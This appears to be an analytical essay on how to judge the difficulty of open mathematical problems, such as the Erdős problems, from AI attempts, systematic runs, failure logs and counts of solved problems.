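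*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models one person deciding which approach to try next. Each approach may or may not be valid, independently of the others, and valid approaches succeed quickly on an easy problem and slowly on a hard one. When an approach fails, the solver becomes more doubtful that the approach is valid and that the problem is easy. If a second approach then fails, the problem looks harder still, which makes it more likely that the first was valid but slow. The best strategy is therefore to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never benefit from returning to an abandoned approach.

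Unlike the solver in that model, mathematicians often don't know which approaches others have abandoned, so the next person may well start with one of them. Published partial results can also keep people on the same approach, because a paper that gets as far as 1.399 encourages readers to push its method further.

Failures can also be correlated across problems. The method from Problem 1196 also proved a conjecture about chains of divisors (Problem 1217) and a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as a unifying statement for the area. Anyone who had counted these as separate difficult problems would have counted one missing idea several times. However, Alexeev and colleagues say that Problem 143, which asks a similar question about real numbers, remains challenging with their techniques.

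### What logs of failed AI attempts could add

AI attempts can be recorded much more fully than people ever recorded their own, since each one leaves a transcript. But, as Tao (2026) wrote in January, people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little incentive to report it, and such reports are less likely to spread than successes. He recommended a public log that the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had started. According to the log, the true success rate on the Erdős problems was a percent or two, with the successes concentrated among the easiest problems.

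The log, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, contained mostly attempts by GPT-5.2 Pro when it began. Reviewers can mark an attempt as incorrect, partial, plausible, accepted, already known, or a technicality that answers the wording but not the intended question. These labels help in estimating difficulty because only some of them mark a failed attempt. But many entries may have no review, and according to the site, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution.

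A count of failures also means little unless we know how much effort went into each one. On one day in late November 2026, according to Left to Solve, the agents of 119 people took on 1,109 problems from its collection and produced 357 proofs that Lean accepted. No open problem had yet been solved there, and most of the accepted proofs were of results already known. This is little evidence that the open problems are hard. The site had apparently been accepting proofs for only about a day, some of the 1,109 problems were known results that lacked a proof in Lean, and an agent may have given up on a problem after a few minutes, which is too short for a serious attempt.

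Knowing which approach each failed attempt took would help most in judging a problem's difficulty. TheoremDB's *A public workspace for machine mathematics* describes a site, still in an early version, that keeps a file for each problem showing what people or agents have proved, which approaches failed and the code behind any computation. Its operators mainly want to stop agents from repeating one another's work, but the files would also let a reader check whether twenty failed attempts used different ideas or the same one. Agents may wrongly treat an approach as ruled out when an earlier attempt merely executed it badly.

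Even a detailed log can be misleading if people decide what to publish after seeing the results. When Tao suggested rerunning GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 1196, he asked anyone who tried it to announce the experiment beforehand and commit to reporting the outcome either way. He suspected that the original success might have been partly a "numbers game", in which people run models thousands of times on the Erdős problems and mostly hear about the few runs that work. The ten reruns suggest that the original success was not just luck. But they cannot correct for how the problem was chosen, since nobody would have rerun the model on 1196 if the first attempt had failed.

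### Failures by similar models

If one model fails on a problem 100 times, its success rate on that problem is probably below 3%, but this estimate applies only to that model. The runs share the same training and tend to have the same gaps, so another run is likely to fail too, while a person or a different kind of system might succeed.

Trying several companies' models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on standard tests and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair with no publicly stated connection did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so the best models' failures may be among the least independent.

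In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging n forecasts whose errors all have correlation r reduces error about as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten models to about 1.3. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.6.

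Those numbers don't carry over directly to mathematics, because the models were older and giving the same wrong forecast is different from failing to find a proof. Averaging also makes poor use of variety, whereas in mathematics one unusual attempt is enough if it works. Still, when several leading models all fail on the same problem, as they have on many of the hardest Erdős problems, their failures shouldn't be counted as separate attempts in the table at the start. Almost all of the ten reruns on Problem 1196 started from the idea of using a random chain, though they built it in several different ways. If that idea had been wrong, those reruns would probably all have failed.

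## What systematic AI runs over lists of open problems found

People who try AI on open problems usually choose which problems to attempt and which results to post. In a systematic run, an AI system attempts every problem in a fixed set, and the people running it count the failures as well as the successes. Two Google DeepMind teams have done this with Erdős problems. Their results give some idea of how many were open through neglect, at least among those within reach of the AI systems of the time.

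### Aletheia's 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's model Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and has a built-in AI checker that looks for errors. The checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and the team examined only those because it could not have graded all 700 by hand.

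Most of the first-round graders were mathematicians working outside their specialities. They tried to discard wrong answers quickly, and accepted that some of their judgments might be wrong. This left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists, who consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. In the end, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200 answers, 137 had fundamental errors and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

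The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. A few problems were faulty as written, but more often Aletheia had misread a term with several accepted meanings, such as "convolution", which can refer to two different operations. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that information.

The team spent more effort checking whether the correct answers were new than on any other step. At one point it thought nine were new. That number fell as team members searched the literature, again when outside experts read a draft, and again after publication, but never because of a mistake in the mathematics.

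The last one concerned Problem 935, which asks three questions about repeated prime factors in products of consecutive integers. Aletheia had answered one of them. Wouter van Doorn, the customer support worker who had discussed Problem 1102 with Tao, pointed out that this question was almost identical to one in Problem 367, where he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, two weeks before the run. Aletheia's logs show that it never opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. The team moved the result from partial solutions to rediscoveries, which gives the following breakdown.

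| What Aletheia did | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem, with no earlier solution known | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution known | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Found a solution that turned out to exist already | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

### Four of the solved problems

Problem 397 is about the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the mth number counts the ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal, if no number appears twice. Aletheia found infinitely many. For every k from 3 upwards, the numbers in positions k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 have the same product as those in positions k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1. When k is 3, positions 3, 4 and 50 match positions 2, 6 and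 49. A few lines of cancellation confirm the formula. The problem closely resembles a Chinese olympiad question that one forum poster called "too easy".

Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them, and whether this number, divided by d^(n−1), approaches a limit as d grows. The limit exists and equals 1/(n − 1)! for n of 2 or more. For example, guaranteeing three distances takes about d²/2 points. Fewer are not enough because there are about d²/2 strings of d + 1 zeros and ones with exactly two ones. Read as coordinates, these strings are points in a d-dimensional slice of space, and any two differ in either two or four places, so only two distances occur. A published upper bound shows that no set with only two distances can be much larger.

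Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had given this answer in a remark in a 1981 paper. Aletheia's reasoning never mentions that paper but repeatedly mentions a 1983 sequel. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source.

No earlier solution has turned up for Problem 652, which concerns how many different distances each of n points in the plane has to the others. A few points can have counts as low as a constant times √n. Erdős asked whether that constant must grow without limit as the number of such points increases. To show that it must, Aletheia took k points with low counts and drew circles around each of them, one for every distance from that point to another. Every other point then lies on k circles, one around each of the k points. János Pach and Micha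 Sharir had proved a limit on how often points and curves can meet, and if the counts were too low, there would be too few circles for so many meetings. Aletheia cited a theorem that does not seem to exist and got the exponents wrong, but its logic was sound and the team corrected the citation.

Problem 1051, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980 according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), took more work. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be increasing whole numbers that grow at least roughly as fast as L^(2^n), for some L above 1. Is the sum of 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … always irrational? Suppose it equals a fraction p/q. Then multiplying the sum from the nth term onwards by q and by the product of the first n numbers always gives a positive integer. But if the numbers grow at exactly the rate L^(2^n), the product of the first n numbers is about L^(2·2^n) and the rest of the sum is about L^(−3·2^n), so the supposed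 integer shrinks towards zero, which is impossible. The sequence could also grow much faster in some places than in others, and much of the proof shows that this cannot happen if the sum is rational.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof of 1051. Four accepted it. The fifth thought that one step, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough, and the five still disagreed after discussing it. The published version comes from a later run. Mathematicians then generalised the result in a research paper, with further help from Aletheia.

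The two partial solutions are simpler. For Problem 654, Aletheia placed points along two perpendicular lines to refute a conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps too optimistic". Elsewhere he had posed a version that also ruled out three points on a line, which Aletheia answered incorrectly. For Problem 1040, Aletheia answered the first of two questions with an elementary example and got the second wrong.

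### Obscurity or difficulty

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". Nine of the 13 already had solutions. In their experts' view, none of the other four results would make a research paper on its own, and some are at the level of a student exercise for someone who knows the literature. The team thinks people may well have found these four answers years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never published them because they did not seem important enough. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly reports that the Erdős solutions of January 2026 are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit.

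A simple solution is weak evidence on its own that a problem was easy, because a proof can be easy to follow and still have been hard to find. Problem 1196, for example, was solved with a fairly simple idea that specialists had missed.

For several of the 13, however, there is better evidence that the problem was easy to solve, and not only easy to understand afterwards. The Bannais answered 1089 in passing. Someone thought 397 suitable for a school competition, although contestants knew that a short solution existed. Van Doorn reached the construction for 935 on his own. A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer shows that he and Ben Lund had worked out the answer to 659 except for one configuration of points. When people keep arriving at the same answer by accident or with modest effort, the problem was probably easy to solve.

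There is no such human solver for 652, so the case for calling it easy rests mainly on the experts' view that it reduces immediately to known results. But GPT-5.2 Pro also solved it, using a 2021 theorem by Surya Mathialagan instead of Pach and Sharir's, so there was more than one way to solve it. Erdős's question appeared in 1997, and the Pach–Sharir paper that the corrected proof cites appeared in 1998, so the problem may have been harder for its first readers than for later ones. Obscurity would then explain why it stayed open after the tools existed, but not necessarily why it was open at first.

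The evidence that obscurity kept a problem open is weakest for Problem 1051. Other mathematicians had published on closely related problems without fully resolving this one, so people with the right training had at least come close to it. The team says the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions Aletheia answered, with the possible exception of 1051, which it tentatively calls "slightly non-trivial".

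"Obscurity" also covers both problems that no specialist ever looked at and problems that a specialist solved in ten minutes but did not bother to write up. Only the first kind is neglected in the sense that nobody seriously tried it. This distinction matters if we use the 13 to estimate how many Erdős problems nobody ever tried, but it matters little for judging the AI, since a specialist could have solved either kind with little effort.

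The conclusion also applies only to the problems that Aletheia resolved. Any solver of limited ability will mostly solve the easiest problems on a list, so its successes will look easy however hard the rest are. The remaining 687 problems could include many more neglected ones or hardly any.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, close to the one to two percent that The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported for attempts in Ivanisvili and Seven's public log. This overstates the chance that Aletheia could prove an open conjecture, because five of the 13 results are successful literature searches and four more are rediscoveries. Only two of the 700, or 0.3%, are complete solutions with no known predecessor. Including the partial solutions doubles that rate.

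The 700 problems are also an unreliable denominator for a proof success rate, because an unknown number of them already had published solutions, were misstated, or were too vague for any proof to settle. We can't calculate a success rate for literature search from the five published solutions either, because nobody knows how many there were to find.

Aletheia may also have solved problems for which it got no credit. Its checker let through 137 badly flawed answers, so it may well have rejected some good ones among the 488 that nobody graded. The 50 proofs of unintended statements came from misinterpreting the problems, and some might have become proper solutions, or at least proper attempts, if the prompt had included the site's conventions. Readers can see these weaknesses because Feng and colleagues published the whole breakdown, whereas most announcements of solved problems don't say how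 many were attempted.

### What other solvers found

While the team was checking its results, other people independently obtained five of the 13 (333, 397, 591, 652 and 659). This may mean that few easy problems were left and that everyone was finding the same ones.

Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one solver finds a of the N problems within reach and another finds b, and each solver is equally likely to find any of the N, they should have about ab/N in common. An overlap of m therefore suggests that N is about ab/m.

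At the time of their paper, Feng and colleagues knew of eight problems that AI systems had solved completely, with essentially no human guidance, and whose solutions they did not count as rediscoveries. Aletheia had solved 652 and 1051. Other people's systems had solved seven: 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728 and 729. Only 652 is on both lists, so the formula gives 2 × 7 / 1 = 14 problems within reach. An overlap of one is too small to support much of a conclusion, since the estimate would have been 8 if the other systems had also solved 1051, and there would have been no finite estimate if they had missed 652.

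The formula would probably give too low a number even with more data. Some problems are much easier than others, and both solvers are likely to solve those, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Models trained on much the same mathematics should also overlap more. But Aletheia tried the whole list, while the others chose which problems to try. If they happened to avoid the ones Aletheia could solve, the estimate would be too high. N is also the number of problems that AI could solve around January 2026, which is different from the number of neglected problems.

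Aletheia's systematic run, by a well-resourced team, left behind problems that look just as neglected as the ones it solved. Six of the seven problems on the others' list were presumably among the 700, yet Aletheia got no credit for any of them, and other people's AI systems solved them within about two months. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain four of the six solutions and is also a co-author of the Aletheia paper, stresses that the arguments for those four closely follow earlier human ones.

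Aletheia's run also left unsolved some problems that were not neglected. The unit distance problem was still open in December 2025, so Aletheia presumably tried and failed to solve it five months before an OpenAI model succeeded. Even among the 68 problems that Bloom later chose for their difficulty, solvers had settled 17 by 29 October 2026, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark.

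A later comparison shows how easily one can overstate the overlap between the problems two systems can solve. *h1* (2026) describes an automated prover tested on six Erdős statements that a Google DeepMind system had already resolved. It proved five, and all its attempts on the sixth, from Problem 125, ran into Lean's time limits. This result may make the overlap look too high, because the testers chose the six statements for the DeepMind system's success on them. To learn how many problems only one of the two systems could solve, they would also have had to run the new prover on problems the DeepMind system had failed to solve.

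### A search with computer-checked proofs

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that they had run the AI system AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős statements written in Lean. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

AlphaProof Nexus keeps a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files that may still have gaps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a sketch and try to improve it, using Lean's error messages to find mistakes. They can pass a single gap to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover. A smaller model ranks the sketches by how plausible, clear and original they look, and the system works more often on the higher-ranked ones. It stops when a sketch has no gaps and passes the final check. A much simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in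 Lean also resolved the nine statements when the team tried it on them, though it cost more on the hardest.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements come from only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants from the commentary on Bloom's site. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. For 26, the system disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than disproving the original. The site also marks 741 as solved, but part of it depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and one possible reading is still open. The system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of 138, so both remained open.

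Nine of the 353 statements is 2.5%. The four clear cases can't be divided by 353 in the same way, because the 353 statements come from a smaller number of distinct problems. The statements are the ones volunteers had written in Lean, which favours questions with precise wording and familiar definitions, so they aren't a random sample of Bloom's list. Counting failures also raises the cost of each resolved statement to around 39 times the price of a single attempt, if failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones. If an attempt cost $300, that would be well over $10,000.

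Lean rejects flawed proofs like the 137, so it would have saved Aletheia's graders most of their work, but it would not have caught the 50 valid proofs of the wrong statement. Contributors to the collection that Tsoukalas and colleagues used have fixed 291 faulty statements so far. *Formal Conjectures* describes how repeated attempts to write Problem 978 in Lean showed that the original question needed several extra conditions, which were then added to the ordinary wording.

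A formal search can also miss problems that an informal one would solve, because proofs are much longer in Lean. Aletheia's argument for problem 1051 takes a couple of pages. The Lean version of the paper that generalises it runs to 8,513 lines, according to *LeanMarathon*, and Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, had failed to produce one after tens of hours. This is one reason the formal search's 2.5% and Aletheia's 1.9% are hard to compare.

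### Conjectures with even less history

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the OEIS, the catalogue of integer sequences, and resolved 44 of them, or 9%. That is more than three times the rate for the Erdős statements.

These conjectures had probably received much less attention than the Erdős problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and that for 47%, the catalogue lists no outside links or references for the sequence. Even the other 53% may not have had much attention, because a paper about a sequence may ignore the conjecture attached to it.

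The higher success rate is what one would expect if neglected lists contain more easy problems, but the way the conjectures were chosen also helps explain it. The team began with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, non-trivial, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. (Eight later dropped out for technical reasons.) The selection therefore favoured conjectures that were both obscure and suited to the system. Integer sequences are also easy to describe in Lean. All of these factors contribute to the difference between 9% and 2.5%, and there is no way to tell how much of it comes from neglect alone.

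Three months later, Adamczewski reran the same 492 conjectures with general-purpose models, giving each model a few basic tools, up to $50 per conjecture and one attempt at the whole set. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Even if Opus solved all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, it must also have solved at least 103 (23%) of the 448 on which the earlier system had failed. Opus was released about three months after the model AlphaProof Nexus used, and its cost per solution was similar. On a random 100 of the conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44.

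A failed systematic run is quite weak evidence that a problem is hard. The May run resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures, and more than a fifth of the remaining 448 had been resolved by August.

The successes cost an average of $6 to $10 each, depending on the model. If each of Opus's 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the total comes to about $127 per resolved conjecture, still far below the cost of a few weeks of a specialist's time.

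Some of the conjectures were also easier for a computer than for a person. In 2013 Sun conjectured an upper limit on how many numbers of the form 2^k − k one needs before they leave every possible remainder on division by n. A model found that the limit fails at n = 550,172 and proved this in Lean, for $56. Before fast computers, a serious attempt to settle such a conjecture could have failed, so it is not "easy" in quite the way that 397 is.

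The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear levelling off by $200. Cotton-Barratt's model predicts roughly this pattern when difficulty is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. The conjectures did not divide sharply into easy ones that the models solved at once and hard ones that no amount of money would help with.

Access to a large library of mathematics papers made no difference on the random sample of 100 OEIS conjectures. By contrast, five of Aletheia's 13 results were solutions that had already been published, and its solution to problem 652 depended on a published theorem. The OEIS conjectures may have been so obscure that the literature contained little of use, or the models may have already known the results they needed.

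### Telling a model that a problem is open

Scientific American reports that Barreto and Liam Price began by giving a free version of ChatGPT problems chosen at random from Bloom's site. They soon noticed that the prompt's wording seemed to matter. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was, which Barreto described as "gaslighting" the model.

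They drew this from experience and, as far as they have described it, did not run the same problems with and without the label and count the results. Any improvement could also have come from their getting better at prompting as they changed their prompts after failures. But the effect is plausible, because in the text that models learn from, "open problem" usually introduces a discussion of partial results and obstacles rather than a solution. A model told that a problem is open may therefore write a survey, or stop early and report that the question remains unresolved.

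If the effect is real, the label "open" can deter models much as it can deter mathematicians. A model would properly attempt a question that looks like a homework exercise, but only summarize why it is hard if the same question were marked "open". According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196. That is consistent with the idea, but the article doesn't show that the model would have failed if he had mentioned the problem's status.

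A proper test would be inexpensive. Researchers could run the same model several times on each of a few hundred problems, including some with known but obscure solutions, using the same budget each time and choosing at random whether the prompt calls the problem open, solved or neither. They would also need to count false proofs, since telling a model that a solution exists may make it more likely to produce a false one. If Lean checked the output, dealing with false proofs would take little more than computer time.

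In the Lean collection, each unsolved problem carries the tag "research open" directly above its statement, where any model given the original file can read it. If such tags lower the success rate, some of the failures in the systematic runs are partly due to the tag, and models might solve a few of those problems if that line were removed.

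## How counts of solved problems mislead about capability

Feng and colleagues reported what happened to all 700 problems they tried. Most news about AI and mathematics reports only the number solved, such as ten open problems by a new model or fifty by AI so far. Readers can mistake these totals for scores, although they leave out how many problems were tried.

Tao (2026) explains why counts of solved problems mislead about capability in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. Most of the public evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they paid for, how much people helped, or how close the problem was to something already in print. Adamczewski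 and Bloom repeat these complaints and add that hardly anyone runs different models on the same problems, so we can't tell which model is best or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

Tao writes the disputed claim as a template: at some point soon, some AI tools will manage some research tasks in some fields, at some expense and with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. A count of solved problems fills in very few of the blanks marked "some".

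### What an announcement leaves out

People who try AI on open problems usually choose ones it has a chance of solving, so a system that solves ten of these may fail on nearly all the others. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that many AI companies were putting resources into solving some problem so they could say they had done it. He thought some were doing real science and others mainly publicity. He recalled an OpenAI paper in which researchers took about ten problems from conference proceedings and solved one, which gives some sense of the success rate.

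On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, it said, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That number can't be worked out from the ten proofs, but the success rate and the cost per solution depend on it. Each solution cost under $2,000 if there were no failures, but about $200,000 if there were 990, which would make the success rate 1%.

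Solving a problem can cost far more than the successful attempt alone, once failed attempts are counted. In Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts on 68 hard conjectures from Bloom's site, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra resolved five. The cheapest successful attempt on each of the five cost between $47 and $617, less than $1,600 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

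OpenAI gave a rough total for the problems it had tried when it released several hundred manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, the company posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it selected into 372 families. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because OpenAI chose which outputs to include and a single family can contain a main theorem, its consequences and a second proof. Because some results are related in this way, the 719 manuscripts in the catalogue are not 719 separate discoveries.

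Human help is harder to measure because companies have mostly not published the prompts and conversations behind their results. Adamczewski and Bloom think the people involved were probably mathematically sophisticated and may have steered the search to an unknown degree. Results that each count as one solved problem can also take very different amounts of computing. The proof for Problem 1196 took one model about 80 minutes. For its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once, and they exchanged some 2.7 million messages in 88 hours.

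It can also be unclear how much of a solution is new. People could trace Problem 397 to a competition question because the question was public, but unpublished sources are harder to trace. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that after OpenAI's ten results in August, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

### Every solution counts as one

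Bloom has criticised using his list as a benchmark, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have already put into them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance problem and for Problems 146 and 183, which were also famous in their fields. A count of solved problems gives each of those three the same weight as Problem 397.

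Much also depends on what one counts. A community wiki records AI work on the Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* gives the number of problems in each of the wiki's categories as of 30 June 2026. The largest categories are below.

| Category on the wiki | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with no significant human help, no comparable result found in print | 57 |
| The same, but a comparable result turned up afterwards | 24 |
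| The same, but building on a comparable result already known | 37 |
| AI with significant human help | 116 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 |
| Writing a statement or proof in a computer-checkable language | 184 |

Adding several rows together can inflate the total because the categories overlap. The wiki also mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so even the 57 may not all be solved problems. It does not record how many problems people tried.

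In his caveats on the wiki, Tao warns readers against treating it as a scoreboard. As The Decoder reports them, the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, earlier solutions keep turning up, and people rarely report failures, so the entries can't give a true success rate. For the same reasons, readers can't rank two systems by their number of entries. One system might have solved five problems that nobody had tried, and the other a single problem that specialists had worked on for decades.

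Bloom roughly estimated for Epoch AI that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five Erdős problems as significant and difficult as the ones he would choose for a benchmark. That is less than a tenth of the 57 in the table's first row. The two figures have different dates and rules, but either could fairly be given as the number of Erdős problems AI had solved by the summer.

### How a success rate can hide progress

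A systematic run through a list of open problems avoids some of these flaws, because it counts the problems attempted as well as those solved. But its success rate still depends on which problems are on the list at the time. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a list has 70 easy problems and 630 hard ones. System A solves 20% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, or 14 of 700, which is 2%. Other people and systems then solve another 36 easy problems, and the curator removes all 50 solved problems from the list. A year later, somebody runs system B on the remaining 650. B solves half of the 20 easy problems and 0.5% of the hard ones, about 13 problems, which is again 2%.

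B is two and a half times as good as A at easy problems and can solve some hard ones, which A could not do at all. A reader would miss this by comparing the published rates, which show no improvement, or the totals, which show a slight decline. The improvement is clear if both systems try the same list.

| | Original list (70 easy, 630 hard) | Later list (20 easy, 630 hard) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 14 (2%) | 4 (0.6%) |
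| System B | 38 (5%) | 13 (2%) |

This assumes that the 20 leftover easy problems are no harder than the original 70. They would probably be somewhat harder, since other solvers had already skipped them or failed to solve them, so both systems would do worse on the later list than the table shows.

Something like the first half of this example seems to have happened in early 2026. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, almost all of which had basically no literature. For about a month, models had solved some of them on their own, but then this stopped. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem, which had produced minor observations and some old solutions but no new solution by AI alone. He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, moving in the dark among walls of very different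 heights. The models had not got worse, but they had already solved the problems they could, and solving more would take a better model.

In the same interview, Tao put the success rate of AI tools at perhaps 1% or 2% "on any given problem". This rate can hardly apply to each problem separately, because three independent runs over 600 problems would then have produced between 18 and 36 solutions. It makes more sense as an average over a few problems that the models could solve fairly reliably and many more that they could not solve at all, so it describes neither group. In January, Tao had written that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

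The mixture can also shift the other way. If the curator in the example had added 70 new easy problems, A could have solved another 14 in a second run, doubling its total without any change in its ability. Bloom's list has kept growing, and by Willems's figures new entries replaced perhaps a quarter of its open problems between September 2025 and October 2026. It is unknown whether the new problems are easier or harder than the ones they replaced, so one system's success rate on the list in one year can't safely be compared with another's in the next.

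### When "it was easy" explains every success

People who know all this can make the opposite mistake. Litt told Epoch AI that when an AI solves a problem, the signal is partly "the AI is capable" and partly "the problem is easy". He said mathematicians tend to choose the second explanation and conclude that they needn't change their minds, and he thought they were right to some extent.

Suppose we have one of the two imaginary systems and think it equally likely to be A or B. It solves a problem chosen at random from the original list. B was more likely to do that, so the chance that we have B rises to 73%. If an expert then tells us that the problem was easy, the chance falls only to 71%, because B is better at easy problems too. So the fact that a problem was easy is not by itself a good reason to ignore the success.

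The fact that a solved problem was easy is a good reason to discount the solution when somebody has selected which success to report. If a company tries a system on all 700 problems and we hear about one easy solution, we learn almost nothing about whether the system is A or B, since either would almost certainly have solved at least one. A solution to a hard problem would show that the system is B, because A never solves any, while B has about a 96% chance of solving at least one of the 630 hard problems. But we can only draw that conclusion if we can recognise the problem as hard. If we decide that every problem an AI solves must have been easy, then no solution can count against the view that it only solves easy problems.

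Litt suggested some ways to avoid this. Mathematicians can say which problems they think are hard before any system tries them. Once a problem is solved, they can ask whether the same proof would excite them if a human had found it. They could also wait five years and count the new results that use the proof's ideas. The unit distance solution did well on this last test almost immediately. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted its main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

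Mathematicians judge problems by their solutions whether a human or a machine solves them. Litt and Aaron Landesman solved a forty-year-old problem in 2025 but did not publish the solution in the *Annals of Mathematics* because it turned out not to be that interesting. Still, a disappointing proof lowers the value of the result more than it lowers the difficulty of finding it. Litt thinks an AI deserves credit for solving a problem that has had plenty of attention, even if its proof is a long grind, because grinding is a useful skill for a mathematician.

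He also noted that well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have very short proofs, which would happen fairly often if mathematicians were bad at spotting easy problems. He took this as mild evidence that when people actually work on a problem, either they solve it or it is hard. "Low-hanging fruit" is therefore a much better explanation when AI solves a problem with no literature than when it solves one that specialists have written about for decades, though there are exceptions such as Problem 1196.

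### Two judgments from January 2026

Litt thought at the time that the open problems AI had solved, with or without human help, were about as hard as an easy or middling problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He would expect a strong high school student or undergraduate to solve one in a couple of hours.

There were good reasons for this comparison. The leading models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, so it explained their new successes by an ability they were already known to have. Problem 397 was also close to a contest question. Litt was not belittling the results. He said he would have thought one of these proofs was cool if a human had shown it to him, and he felt the same about the AI's.

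The comparison has limits, some of which Litt pointed out. He doesn't much like measuring difficulty by how long people take to solve a problem. Contestants use a small set of techniques, while a researcher may have to try anything, and a professional might well take longer than a contestant on the same question. More importantly, he was describing the problems that AI had solved. To find the upper limit of its ability, one would also need to know which harder problems it had tried and failed to solve, and how much effort it had spent on them.

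Daniel Litt's expectations changed quickly. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave three-to-one odds. In the January interview he still put AI's chances at about 25%, or a little higher, but by February he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He also said in January that one of the existing lines of attack on the Riemann hypothesis had about a 15% chance of succeeding within ten years. That November, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude and released it in Lean.

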